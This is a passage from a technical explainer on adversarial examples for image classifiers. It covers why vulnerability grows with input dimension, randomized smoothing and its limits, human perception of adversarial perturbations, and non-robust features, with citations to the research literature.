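The example assumes that the weights are independent of the images, which training is meant to prevent. Suppose instead that two classes differ by an amount t in every coordinate, up in some and down in others, and that the classifier has learned this pattern exactly, with weights of +1/√d and -1/√d. The scores of the two classes then differ by t × √d. If the boundary is midway between them, an image from either class has a margin of half that difference. The matched attack shifts the score by e × √d. The margin and the shift both grow in proportion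 to √d, so the attack succeeds if e is more than half of t, whatever the dimension. The clustered points in the previous section kept their labels for the same reason. Larger images make a classifier more vulnerable only if the gap between the class scores grows more slowly than the shift from the attack.

The weights in the example are also independent of one another. Suppose instead that we enlarge every picture by turning each pixel into a block of 64 identical ones, and give each new pixel 1/64 of the old weight. Each picture's score stays the same, and so does the sum of the absolute weights, so the attacker gains nothing from having 64 times as many coordinates. These weights shrink in proportion to 1/d rather than 1/√d.

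Random signs cancel out because they are independent. Brightening the whole picture by e shifts the score by e times the sum of the weights. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the shift is again about 0.03. If most of the weights were positive, the same brightening would shift the score nearly as much as the matched attack.

### From one unit to a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth holds for a wide class of deep ReLU networks as they are before training. The network may consist of fully connected layers or of convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter all over the image. Their main conditions are:

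- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The weights have mean zero and a variance of 2/n in a unit with n inputs.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights in the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every input coordinate has statistically the same connections to the output.

A common way of setting initial weights meets the conditions on the weights by design. The condition on ReLUs is an approximation, and convolutional networks meet the last condition except near the edges of the image.

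The rate at which an output changes with a pixel is the sum, over all unblocked paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path. Because the weights are uncorrelated, the products for different paths are too, so the average squared rate is the sum of the products' average squares. Each unit with n inputs along a path contributes a factor of 1/n to that path's average square, which is 2/n from its weight times the 1/2 chance that its ReLU lets the signal through.

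Suppose a walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing one incoming connection at random at each unit. The probability that it takes a particular path is the product of the same factors of 1/n. Every walk ends at an input coordinate, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1, and the walk ends at each of the d coordinates with probability 1/d. The average squared rate is therefore 1/d, however deep or wide the network is. A typical rate is 1/√d, so the sum of d absolute rates grows like √d.

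This result does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues think the principle extends to them. Starting with smaller weights does not solve the problem, because the signal then fades in a deep network and training fails. According to a further theorem, averaging neighbouring values inside the network should make it more robust. Networks with averaging layers were more robust after training, but less so than predicted.

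### What happens after training

Training breaks the independence of the weights, so the theorem does not apply to a trained classifier. To test how much of its result still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, which raised d from 3,072 to as much as 196,608, a factor of 64. For each size, they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters and very similar structures. They then attacked the networks with changes of at most 0.08% of the brightness range, a fifth of one 8-bit step.

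On held-out images, the sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size.

The enlarged pictures contain no more information than the originals. A network that averaged each block of copied pixels would have been exactly as robust as one for small pictures, so the extra vulnerability came from the networks and their ordinary training, not from the data.

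Adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on d. As the training perturbations got larger, vulnerability rose more slowly with √d, until the dependence disappeared. Accuracy barely dropped at first, but it began to fall when the dependence was nearly gone. For a given accuracy, vulnerability ended up about the same at all four sizes, as if the networks had learned to shrink the pictures back to 32 pixels. This is easy when the larger pictures are made by copying pixels. Real photographs at several resolutions, which a later section covers, are a harder test.

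The √d growth survived only on held-out images. On the training images, the gradients became independent of d even without adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suspect that the growth survives because networks return to something like their initial gradients away from the images they were trained on.

This argument relies on gradients, which are exact only for very small changes. In the paper's experiments, however, the size of the gradient almost perfectly predicted how often attacks succeeded, including attacks that take many steps.

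### Random noise and partly random noise

The table of shifts compares two perturbations of equal size. To produce the same shift, a random perturbation must be much larger than one along the shortest route to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a step whose direction has cosine c with the shortest route must have length r/c to reach it. For a random direction, c is typically 1/√d, so the step must be about √d times r. That is 55 times the shortest distance at d = 3,072 and 388 times at d = 150,528.

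Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to noise that is only partly random. Their attacker can use only mixtures of m random patterns, in any proportions. On average, the patterns capture m/d of the squared length of the shortest route, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times r. With m = 1 this is random noise, and with m = d it is an ordinary attack.

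The perturbation needed grows with the square root of the ratio of total dimensions to usable ones, so an attacker who can use 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in many sizes and positions. There were 228 times as many coordinates as patterns, so by the formula the perturbation would be about 15 times the minimum. It changed the network's answer to "pineapple", but the altered picture looked the same as the original. These patterns were not random, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

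For networks, the result requires a nearly flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. If m is a hundredth of d, the ball's radius must be more than 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Nobody can check this everywhere in thousands of dimensions, but in two-dimensional slices through three classifiers, the boundaries were almost straight except at corners where the regions of several classes meet.

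A more direct test compared the formula with measured perturbations for four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images each. For values of m from d/100 to d/4, the perturbations were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size. The theorem is much looser for a single random direction, because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away.

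Fawzi and colleagues call the factor of √d a blessing of dimensionality. A classifier can tolerate a good deal of random noise even when an image is very close to the boundary. The same factor makes tolerance of random noise weak evidence of security.

This cancellation also explains why training on random noise did so little in an early experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and another with noise drawn evenly from between -0.25 and 0.25. Under the fast gradient sign attack, the two networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits, respectively. The original network misclassified 89.4%, and adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. Random noise has no effect on a weighted sum on average, so many of the noisy digits were no harder for the network than clean ones.

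### How errors in noise reveal a nearby boundary

If a classifier makes even a few mistakes when random noise is added to an image, its decision boundary must be fairly close to that image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to predict how close.

Suppose the boundary is flat and someone adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate of an image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary affects whether the image crosses it, and that part is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A normal variable lands more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so if 1% of the noisy copies get the wrong label, the boundary is about 0.23 away from the original image.

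In general, the distance is -σ × Φ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. For a given σ and μ, the length of the noise grows with the dimension d, as about σ√d, but the distance stays the same.

| d | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
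| 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 |

In three dimensions, an error rate of 1% would be unsurprising, because the boundary is slightly farther away than the noise typically reaches. At d = 3,072, the noise is more than 20 times as long as the distance to the boundary, yet 99% of the noisy images still fall on the correct side.

To test whether networks fit this picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image reached a 1% error rate, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the line that a flat boundary predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most from that line, with errors farther away than predicted. A separate network, trained adversarially on MNIST, did not fit at all. It resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better on noisy images.

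Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as the error rate in noise would suggest, and that no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to a picture of a panda, an ImageNet network classified it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it 0.246 away, and PGD found a "miniature poodle" at 0.189. However, another attack found a different wrong label, "indri", at 0.024. The rate of one kind of error is evidently a poor guide to how near the others are.

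For the clean image, the formula is an approximation that fits many networks. For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an exact bound. If the error rate in noise is μ and below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within -σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. A flat boundary is the best case, with exactly half of the copies within that distance. Noisy images are therefore bound to be somewhat vulnerable unless the error rate in noise is essentially zero, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit.

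The error rate in random noise must be closer to zero than one might expect. In the worked example above, an image needs a margin of about 1.4 to survive an 8/255 attack at d = 3,072. With a flat boundary at that distance, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cause an error less than once in 10^43 tries. If the boundary were only 0.6 away, the classifier would fail once in a billion tries, and no test with random noise could distinguish the two cases. By comparison, Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.15, and it classified 77.5% of noisy test images correctly.

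Testing in noise is still useful for identifying defences that don't work. Several published defences, including JPEG compression of the input, had seemed to work only because they left attackers without a usable gradient. None of them improved results in noise either, so a simple test would have raised doubts before anyone designed a better attack.

Small changes can also cause misclassification when they are neither random nor designed to fool the network. An ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures classified 57% of very noisy test images correctly. Its accuracy was 10% on compressed versions of the same images, which people find hard to tell apart from the uncompressed ones. Compression errors are not independent from pixel to pixel, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel.

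### Randomized smoothing

The link between noise and distance can also be used to defend a classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from any existing one. To label an image, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. Others had proposed the method before, with weaker guarantees.

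Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy of the image. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives that answer for every image within an L2 distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, this distance is 0.23, the same as before. Ford and colleagues used it as the distance at which the original classifier fails, assuming a flat boundary. The smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same within this distance, whatever the shape of the original classifier's boundary.

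The proof covers all classifiers that give the top answer with probability p around the image. When an attacker moves the image by a distance s, that probability falls the most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, it falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - s/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The result stays above one half as long as s is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so every other classifier also keeps its top answer within this radius. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because the classifier might have a flat boundary.

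In practice nobody knows p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if every copy gets the same label, that many samples can certify a radius of only about four times σ. The original classifier must also work on very noisy images, so they trained it on noisy images.

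Certified accuracy on ImageNet is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that holds to at least the stated radius. The last column converts the radius into brightness steps at d = 150,528.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Guaranteed change per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 steps |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 steps |
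| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 steps |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 steps |

A guarantee up to an L2 distance of R covers changing all d coordinates at once only if each changes by at most R/√d. To cover the change of 4/255 per coordinate that testers allow on ImageNet, R would have to be 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is about four times the noise's standard deviation, σ. The noise would therefore need a σ of at least 1.5, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

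### The limit of 1/√d

The guarantee per coordinate shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if the noise stays the same. Cohen and colleagues argued that it need not shrink, because larger pictures remain recognisable in stronger noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 picture gives a 56 by 56 picture with a quarter of the noise. If the smaller picture is good enough for classification, the larger one can tolerate four times as much noise. The certified radius and √d are then both four times as large, so the guarantee per coordinate is unchanged.

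They also suspected that some other kind of noise might protect directly against changes in every coordinate. Three papers from 2020 made this look unlikely. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) showed that, when noise is drawn independently in each coordinate, no distribution gives a guarantee that scales essentially better with d than the normal distribution's. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) found a similar limit for every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the right answer under noise. It suggests that collecting more information about the original classifier might avoid this limit, though one earlier method that did so took 100 times as long.

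*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that noise that protects every possible classifier against changes of e per coordinate must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to d × e² in 99% of the coordinates. The paper concluded that for large images the noise will eventually drown out the useful information. The noise must grow, but whether it drowns out the information depends on the images. If the extra pixels largely repeat one another, a classifier can average the noise away as fast as it grows, as in the 4 by 4 example.

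Some later work describes the L2 guarantee as shrinking too, but the upper bound on the L2 radius quoted in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) does not support this for normal noise of fixed strength σ. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a certain share of the noise. For normal noise, that radius is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave a ceiling of about 5σ at any dimension.

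A review, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), found much theory about the dimension problem but little work on solving it. It lists reducing the input's dimension and a technique called double sampling as possible solutions. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses more information, deriving a new radius from a limit on how fast the original classifier's output can change. It still describes tight guarantees in high dimensions as a challenge.

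Work from 2026 mostly keeps the radius of Cohen and colleagues and tries to reduce the computation it needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to reduce the large number of samples. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the probabilities, so certifying a new image no longer takes many runs of the classifier. Neither changes the conversion from L2 to a limit per coordinate, and the 1/√d barrier still applies to methods that rely on the class probability alone.

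The barrier limits what these methods can prove. Cohen and colleagues showed that if the original classifier is linear, some attack succeeds just beyond the certified radius. For a network, the nearest adversarial example may be much farther away than that radius.

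## Why people see nothing, or noise

The sum over pixels explains how a faint perturbation can move a model's score, but not what a person sees. The distance between the original and changed images does not explain that either. Suppose a plain grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels is changed by raising every pixel inside the outline of a large letter A by 8/255 and lowering every other pixel by 8/255. The L2 distance of this change is 12.2. Static that moves every coordinate up or down by 8/255 at random has the same L2 distance, L-infinity distance and MSE, but people can read the letter, while the static looks like fine grain. Shuffling the entries of a perturbation can turn a picture into noise without changing any of these three measures.

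People see nothing if an adversarial perturbation stays below the thresholds of human vision. They see noise, and still give the image the same label, if the perturbation exceeds those thresholds but lacks the edges and shapes by which people recognise objects. Keeping each pixel's change small helps keep the perturbation below the thresholds, but the arrangement of the changes matters in both cases. High dimension alone cannot make a perturbation look like noise.

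### How much contrast people need

Vision scientists usually measure thresholds with gratings, which are patterns of soft-edged light and dark stripes. A grating's contrast is the difference between its highest and lowest light levels divided by their sum. Its spatial frequency is the number of stripe pairs, or cycles, per degree of visual angle. A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees. In good light, people are most sensitive to gratings of roughly 2 to 5 cycles per degree, which they can see at a contrast of about 0.5%. At 20 cycles per degree they need roughly ten times as much contrast, and beyond 50 or 60 they see no stripes at any contrast.

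To compare these thresholds with an attack, we must convert brightness steps into contrast. A typical screen's light output is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2, so the same number of steps gives more contrast in a dark area than in a bright one.

| Pixel value | Contrast of stripes 1 step up and down | Contrast of stripes 8 steps up and down |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (dark) | 7% | 54% |
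| 128 (middle) | 1.7% | 14% |
| 220 (bright) | 1.0% | 8% |

In practice, light reflected from the screen lowers the figures for dark areas. Still, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues noticed informally that their attack exploited dark regions, where a small change can look larger (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018).

A single step in 8-bit pixel value gives more contrast than people need to see a pattern at the spatial frequency their eyes are most sensitive to. Broad stripes one step above and below mid-grey would be faintly visible on a good screen, and smooth skies in 8-bit photographs sometimes show bands for the same reason. The small change per pixel is therefore only part of why people miss an adversarial perturbation.

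Much of the rest of the explanation is that the pattern is too fine to see easily. If a perturbation alternates from one pixel to the next, each cycle takes two pixels. In a 224 by 224 picture that spans six degrees of the visual field, that is 19 cycles per degree, a frequency at which people already need high contrast to see a pattern. If the picture shrinks to two degrees, the frequency rises to 56 cycles per degree, about the limit of human vision. The same file can therefore look grainy on a large monitor and perfect on a phone.

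Static also contains coarser patterns, but they are weak. Averaging random changes of 8 steps over a block of 8 by 8 pixels leaves a typical change of one step, because the signs mostly cancel. Inside the letter A, the average stays at 8 steps. An eye that combines light over small areas therefore sees the letter much more clearly than the static.

People also see fine detail only in about the central five degrees of their vision, and resolution falls off outside that area. Elsayed and colleagues therefore blurred the input to the networks they attacked, more strongly towards the edge of the picture, so that the attack would not rely on details a person could not see.

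### Sky and grass

Existing texture hides added texture, an effect vision scientists call masking. It is strongest when the two have similar spatial frequencies and orientations. For a clearly visible background grating, the smallest extra contrast people can detect grows in proportion to the background's contrast raised to a power of about 0.6 to 0.7. If this threshold is 0.5% on a blank field, it rises to between 6% and 9% on a background with 30% contrast.

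In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels may differ by only a step or two, so a change of 8/255, or eight steps, becomes the strongest fine detail in that part of the picture. The same change only slightly alters the existing detail in grass, where neighbouring pixels may differ by 50 steps. Static is especially easy to hide there because it spreads its contrast over many frequencies and orientations, with little in any one of them. An attacker could make a patch of perturbation much less visible by moving it from the sky to the grass, without changing the L2 or L-infinity distance between the altered image and the original.

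In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people notice the changes in actual adversarial images. They recruited 330 people online and showed each 50 images of birds at 224 by 224 pixels. The images came in groups of five, each with an unaltered photograph and four versions changed by up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. Participants had to say whether each image had been perturbed.

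People almost always missed the smallest change, 1/255, but they spotted most of the perturbed images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. An attack at 1/255 was enough to cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 73.7% to 0.15% on bird photographs.

The survey made detection easier than it would be in daily life, because participants had seen examples of what to look for. Four out of five images were perturbed, so people who tended to answer "perturbed" would often have been right. Even so, a perturbation can meet a standard limit and still be visible. People usually view the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged, for example, which makes the static coarser and probably easier to see. Redgrave and Czajka consider 8/255 too noticeable for a truly successful attack, although the usual definition does not require the change to be invisible.

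### Why a gradient looks irregular

The best attack on the linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s is the pattern formed by the signs of its 784 weights. Goodfellow and colleagues printed this pattern as a picture and found that a person could not readily connect it with 3s and 7s, though one might expect it to show a 7 with a faint 3 subtracted. The classifier was still accurate on unaltered digits.

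The pattern looks irregular partly because the attack uses only the signs of the weights. Many pixels near the edge of the picture have weights close to zero and barely affect the classifier, but the attack changes them as much as the pixels in the middle.

Another part of the noise comes from training. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. The score then depends only on the sum of their weights, so weights of 5 and -3 give every digit the same score as weights of 1 and 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so any difference in their random starting values remains. If they start at 4 and -4 and training adds 1 to each, they end at 5 and -3. Neighbouring pixels in real digits are only nearly equal, so training does affect the difference, but weakly.

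The two classifiers behave identically on unaltered digits. An attacker who can change each pixel by e can shift the score by 2e if the weights are 1 and 1, and by 8e if they are 5 and -3. The classifier with weights 5 and -3 is more vulnerable because the attack can move the two pixels in opposite directions, which never happens in real digits. The resulting pattern looks like noise, with a light pixel next to a dark one.

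Adversarial training can distinguish between pairs of weights that ordinary training treats as equivalent. For a linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it amounts to subtracting e times the sum of the absolute weights from the score for the correct answer. This penalty is 8e for the pair 5 and -3 but only 2e for the pair 1 and 1, so training favours weights with the same sign. The penalty is also 2e for the pair 2 and 0, so the weights need not form a smooth pattern and can be concentrated on a few pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the weights of a deeper network trained on digits more localised and easier to interpret.

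The same happens in networks for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues, and later Etmann and colleagues, found that adversarially trained networks give more interpretable saliency maps, which show how strongly the answer depends on each pixel. An ordinary network's gradient typically looks like static, while an adversarially trained one's often follows the outline of the object. Redgrave and Czajka used this to have a network mark the important parts of a picture, but its marks still differed from people's. In photographs of birds, people marked only the bird, while the network also marked things around it, such as a hummingbird feeder.

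High dimension partly explains why these changes look like noise. A 224 by 224 colour picture allows 2^150,528 patterns of signs, and nearly all of them look like static. A random pattern is nearly perpendicular to the letter A, or to any other given shape. If a network's gradient has no special relation to shapes that people know, it will almost certainly look like noise. But whether it has such a relation depends on training, and adversarial training makes gradients more recognisable without changing the number of dimensions.

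### Glimpses and close comparisons

To test whether a pattern that looks like noise could still influence people, Elsayed and colleagues showed photographs to 38 people for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. A rapid series of high-contrast random patterns followed each photograph and cut short further processing of it. Participants had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage.

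The perturbations were large enough to notice, changing pixels by up to 32 steps, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Elsayed and colleagues made them by attacking ten networks at once, hoping that a pattern that fools many different networks might also fool people. On two networks not used in the attack, the perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern had the same size and general look, but it changed those two networks' answers less than 1.5% of the time.

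People made more mistakes with the upright pattern than with the flipped one, although the evidence was borderline for spiders and snakes. The difference was modest, at 4 to 9 percentage points according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which seems to describe the same experiment, since the numbers of participants match.

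The upright pattern is unlikely to have caused more mistakes only by covering up useful details. In another condition, participants saw an image of something that was neither of the two choices, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of up to 40 steps designed to make networks answer "dog". Forced to choose between "cat" and "dog", they picked the answer the perturbation was designed to produce more than half the time. Hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

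Brief viewing is an artificial handicap, and 32 steps is a large change. Veerabadran and colleagues removed both problems by asking for comparisons. They put two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as the participant liked, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. The changes were 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, and about 390 people took part in each of three main experiments:

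- One version made networks more confident in the photograph's true class, and the other made them less confident.
- One version pushed networks towards a wrong class, and the other contained the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
- The two versions pushed networks towards two different wrong classes, and participants answered a question about each class in separate blocks.

Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In the experiment with more and less confident versions, the attack might just sharpen one picture and blur the other. The mirrored pattern has the same overall statistics as the original, but it may be easier or harder to see against the photograph. In the experiment with two wrong classes, people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on the question, which a general preference for the clearer picture cannot explain. However, that experiment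 gives people an odd task, such as deciding which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

In all three experiments, people leaned towards the networks' answer by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. The effect was reliable even for changes of 2 steps. At that size, participants in the experiment with two wrong classes agreed with the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. When participants named what was in a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

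People and networks respond to some of the same patterns, but people respond only slightly to patterns that strongly affect a network. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that people were more sensitive to conspicuous perturbations, such as texture added to a clear sky, than to less conspicuous ones. The structure of a perturbation may matter more than how noticeable it is. In a direct comparison, participants preferred patterns from networks built on self-attention, which relates distant parts of a picture to each other, over patterns from convolutional networks. The self-attention patterns contained more edges, and this difference weakly predicted people's choices.

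### Guessing the network's answer

Other experiments use "fooling images", abstract patterns or coloured static that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels as an object. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can guess the network's label. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images, each with the network's label and a randomly chosen alternative. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them did better than chance.

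In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to that last way of counting. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who guesses gets about one right, so two matches are enough to beat chance. The count also included half of the people with exactly one match, so about 45% of blindfolded participants would be counted as agreeing with the network. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half the images.

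The two papers agree that the result is above chance but interpret it differently. Dujmović and colleagues argue that people use crude clues to rule out labels. For example, one image that the network labels "volcano" contains a bright orange curve. That makes "volcano" a better guess than most labels, but the curve would fit a lighter, a missile or a table lamp equally well. When the alternative labels were random, participants' agreement with the network was 49.8%. When all four labels shared such a clue, it fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

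The static images are the most relevant to the question of noise. Zhou and Firestone found that people matched eight of them to their labels 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, but noted that many of the images contain a small object that is visible up close. Dujmović and colleagues made new static images with a gradient-based attack and asked people to choose the right image out of three. People agreed with the networks only at chance level, and no single image did significantly better, although the networks were confident.

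Zhou and Firestone also tested altered versions of normal images. When participants guessed which wrong digit the network had chosen for handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, they agreed with the network 16% of the time on average, against 11% by chance. For photographs with a disturbance in one corner, which sometimes looked like a tiny picture of the wrong object, agreement was 73%, against 50% by chance. People can guess the network's wrong answer when the attack contains a shape they recognise, but these experiments do not show that they can when it contains only static.

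### Patterns that change people's answers

The more recognisable gradients of adversarially trained networks allow a stronger test. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used them to perturb photographs with d = 150,528. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. All the perturbations in the table were within an L2 distance of 30.

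| Source of the perturbation | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Answers stay stable |
| Ordinary network | Answers hardly change |
| Blending in a photograph of another animal | No more answers for that animal than without blending |
| Adversarially trained network, away from the right answer | About 90% no longer give the original answer |
| Adversarially trained network, towards a chosen animal | 60% choose that animal (chance is 11%) |

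The direction of the change explains the difference, since d and the distance limit are the same in every row. Among the networks that Gaziv and colleagues compared, the most effective had been trained against perturbations with an L2 distance of up to 3. When the changes were made with this network, people began to choose the attacker's animal more than 10% of the time at a distance of about 9, which is less than the 12.2 produced by changing every coordinate by 8/255.

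These changes are small only in a geometric sense. Their size, 30, is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. But it still amounts to about 20 brightness steps in a typical coordinate, and the altered pictures contain visible parts of the new animal. It is also doubtful whether people who choose the new animal are making a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled their participants, because people with enough time generally still saw the original object. But in the later experiment, changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original answer. If most people see a different animal, the original label may no longer be right, in which case the picture is not an adversarial example for people.

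The same doubt can arise within the standard limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a defence that runs a network on a picture at several resolutions and combines the results. Some changes of at most 8/255 that fooled the defence also altered what people saw. Most people, like the model, classified one altered picture of a house as a road, and they saw a picture of the sea as a mountain. Standard tests would count the model's answers as errors. The assumption that no change within 8/255 alters the right answer therefore fails for some pictures, and it may fail more often as models rely more on the features people use.

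However, adversarial training does not make a network categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures that two adversarially trained ImageNet networks label differently. They adjusted the inputs of an image generator, rather than altering photographs, until one network gave the label "lion", for example, and the other "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and each of the 1,008 pictures received ten judgements.

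Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, while the other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks had to average 50% overall, because the two in each trial always gave opposite answers and one of them had to match the person. One network could still have done better than the others, but none did. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network with human-like categories would have reached 85.5% or more.

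A fairer comparison used 17 other adversarially trained networks that had not been used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants' answers matched each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people more often. This is not very surprising, because adversarial training directly constrains a network's answers only near its training images, and the pictures in these experiments were farther away.

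### Immune, or sensitive to other directions

As with networks, people's tolerance of random noise is weak evidence that they are immune to chosen changes. At d = 150,528, noise with an L2 distance of 30 moves a picture only about 0.08 in any particular direction. If such noise caused an error 1% of the time and the boundary between two human categories were flat, then by the formula for errors in noise, the boundary would be only 0.18 away. That is far less than the distance a picture moves when every pixel changes by one brightness step.

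The direct evidence is limited because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer. Every attack on people has instead used a direction computed from a network, as attackers do when they cannot inspect a commercial model. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on human sensitivity. Their best patterns had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as to change those of a separately trained network of the same kind. Part of that gap might exist because people are more robust, and part because the network is an imperfect guide to human vision.

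The experiments show that people are not completely immune to adversarial changes. People respond slightly to the directions that fool ordinary networks, and strongly to some directions found using adversarially trained networks. With unlimited viewing and changes of up to 16 steps, the attacks shifted people's choices in close comparisons by only a few percentage points. The large effects came from changes of about 20 steps that drew parts of another animal into the picture. The experiments therefore do not show that people have adversarial examples like the panda, where an unnoticed change completely replaces the answer.

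Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the brain may protect people who have time to look, since the networks they attacked process a picture in a single forward pass. They also suggest that people may still be highly vulnerable, but to different patterns from the ones that such networks produce. No experiment so far can distinguish these explanations. An attack based on a better model of human vision could help, because it would either find small changes that fool people or make it more likely that none exist.

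## What the model picks up from a pattern that looks like noise

People can rarely tell from adversarial static which wrong answer a network will give, but a second network often gives the same one. A perturbation that exploited only an accident in one network's weights should fail on a network with different weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the perturbation is real evidence for the wrong class, of a kind that people do not use.

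### Non-robust features

In a problem with two classes, the label y is 1 for one class and -1 for the other. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any rule that turns an image x into a number f(x), scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image, within a set limit, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero, because a small change then turns the feature into evidence for the wrong class.

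Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

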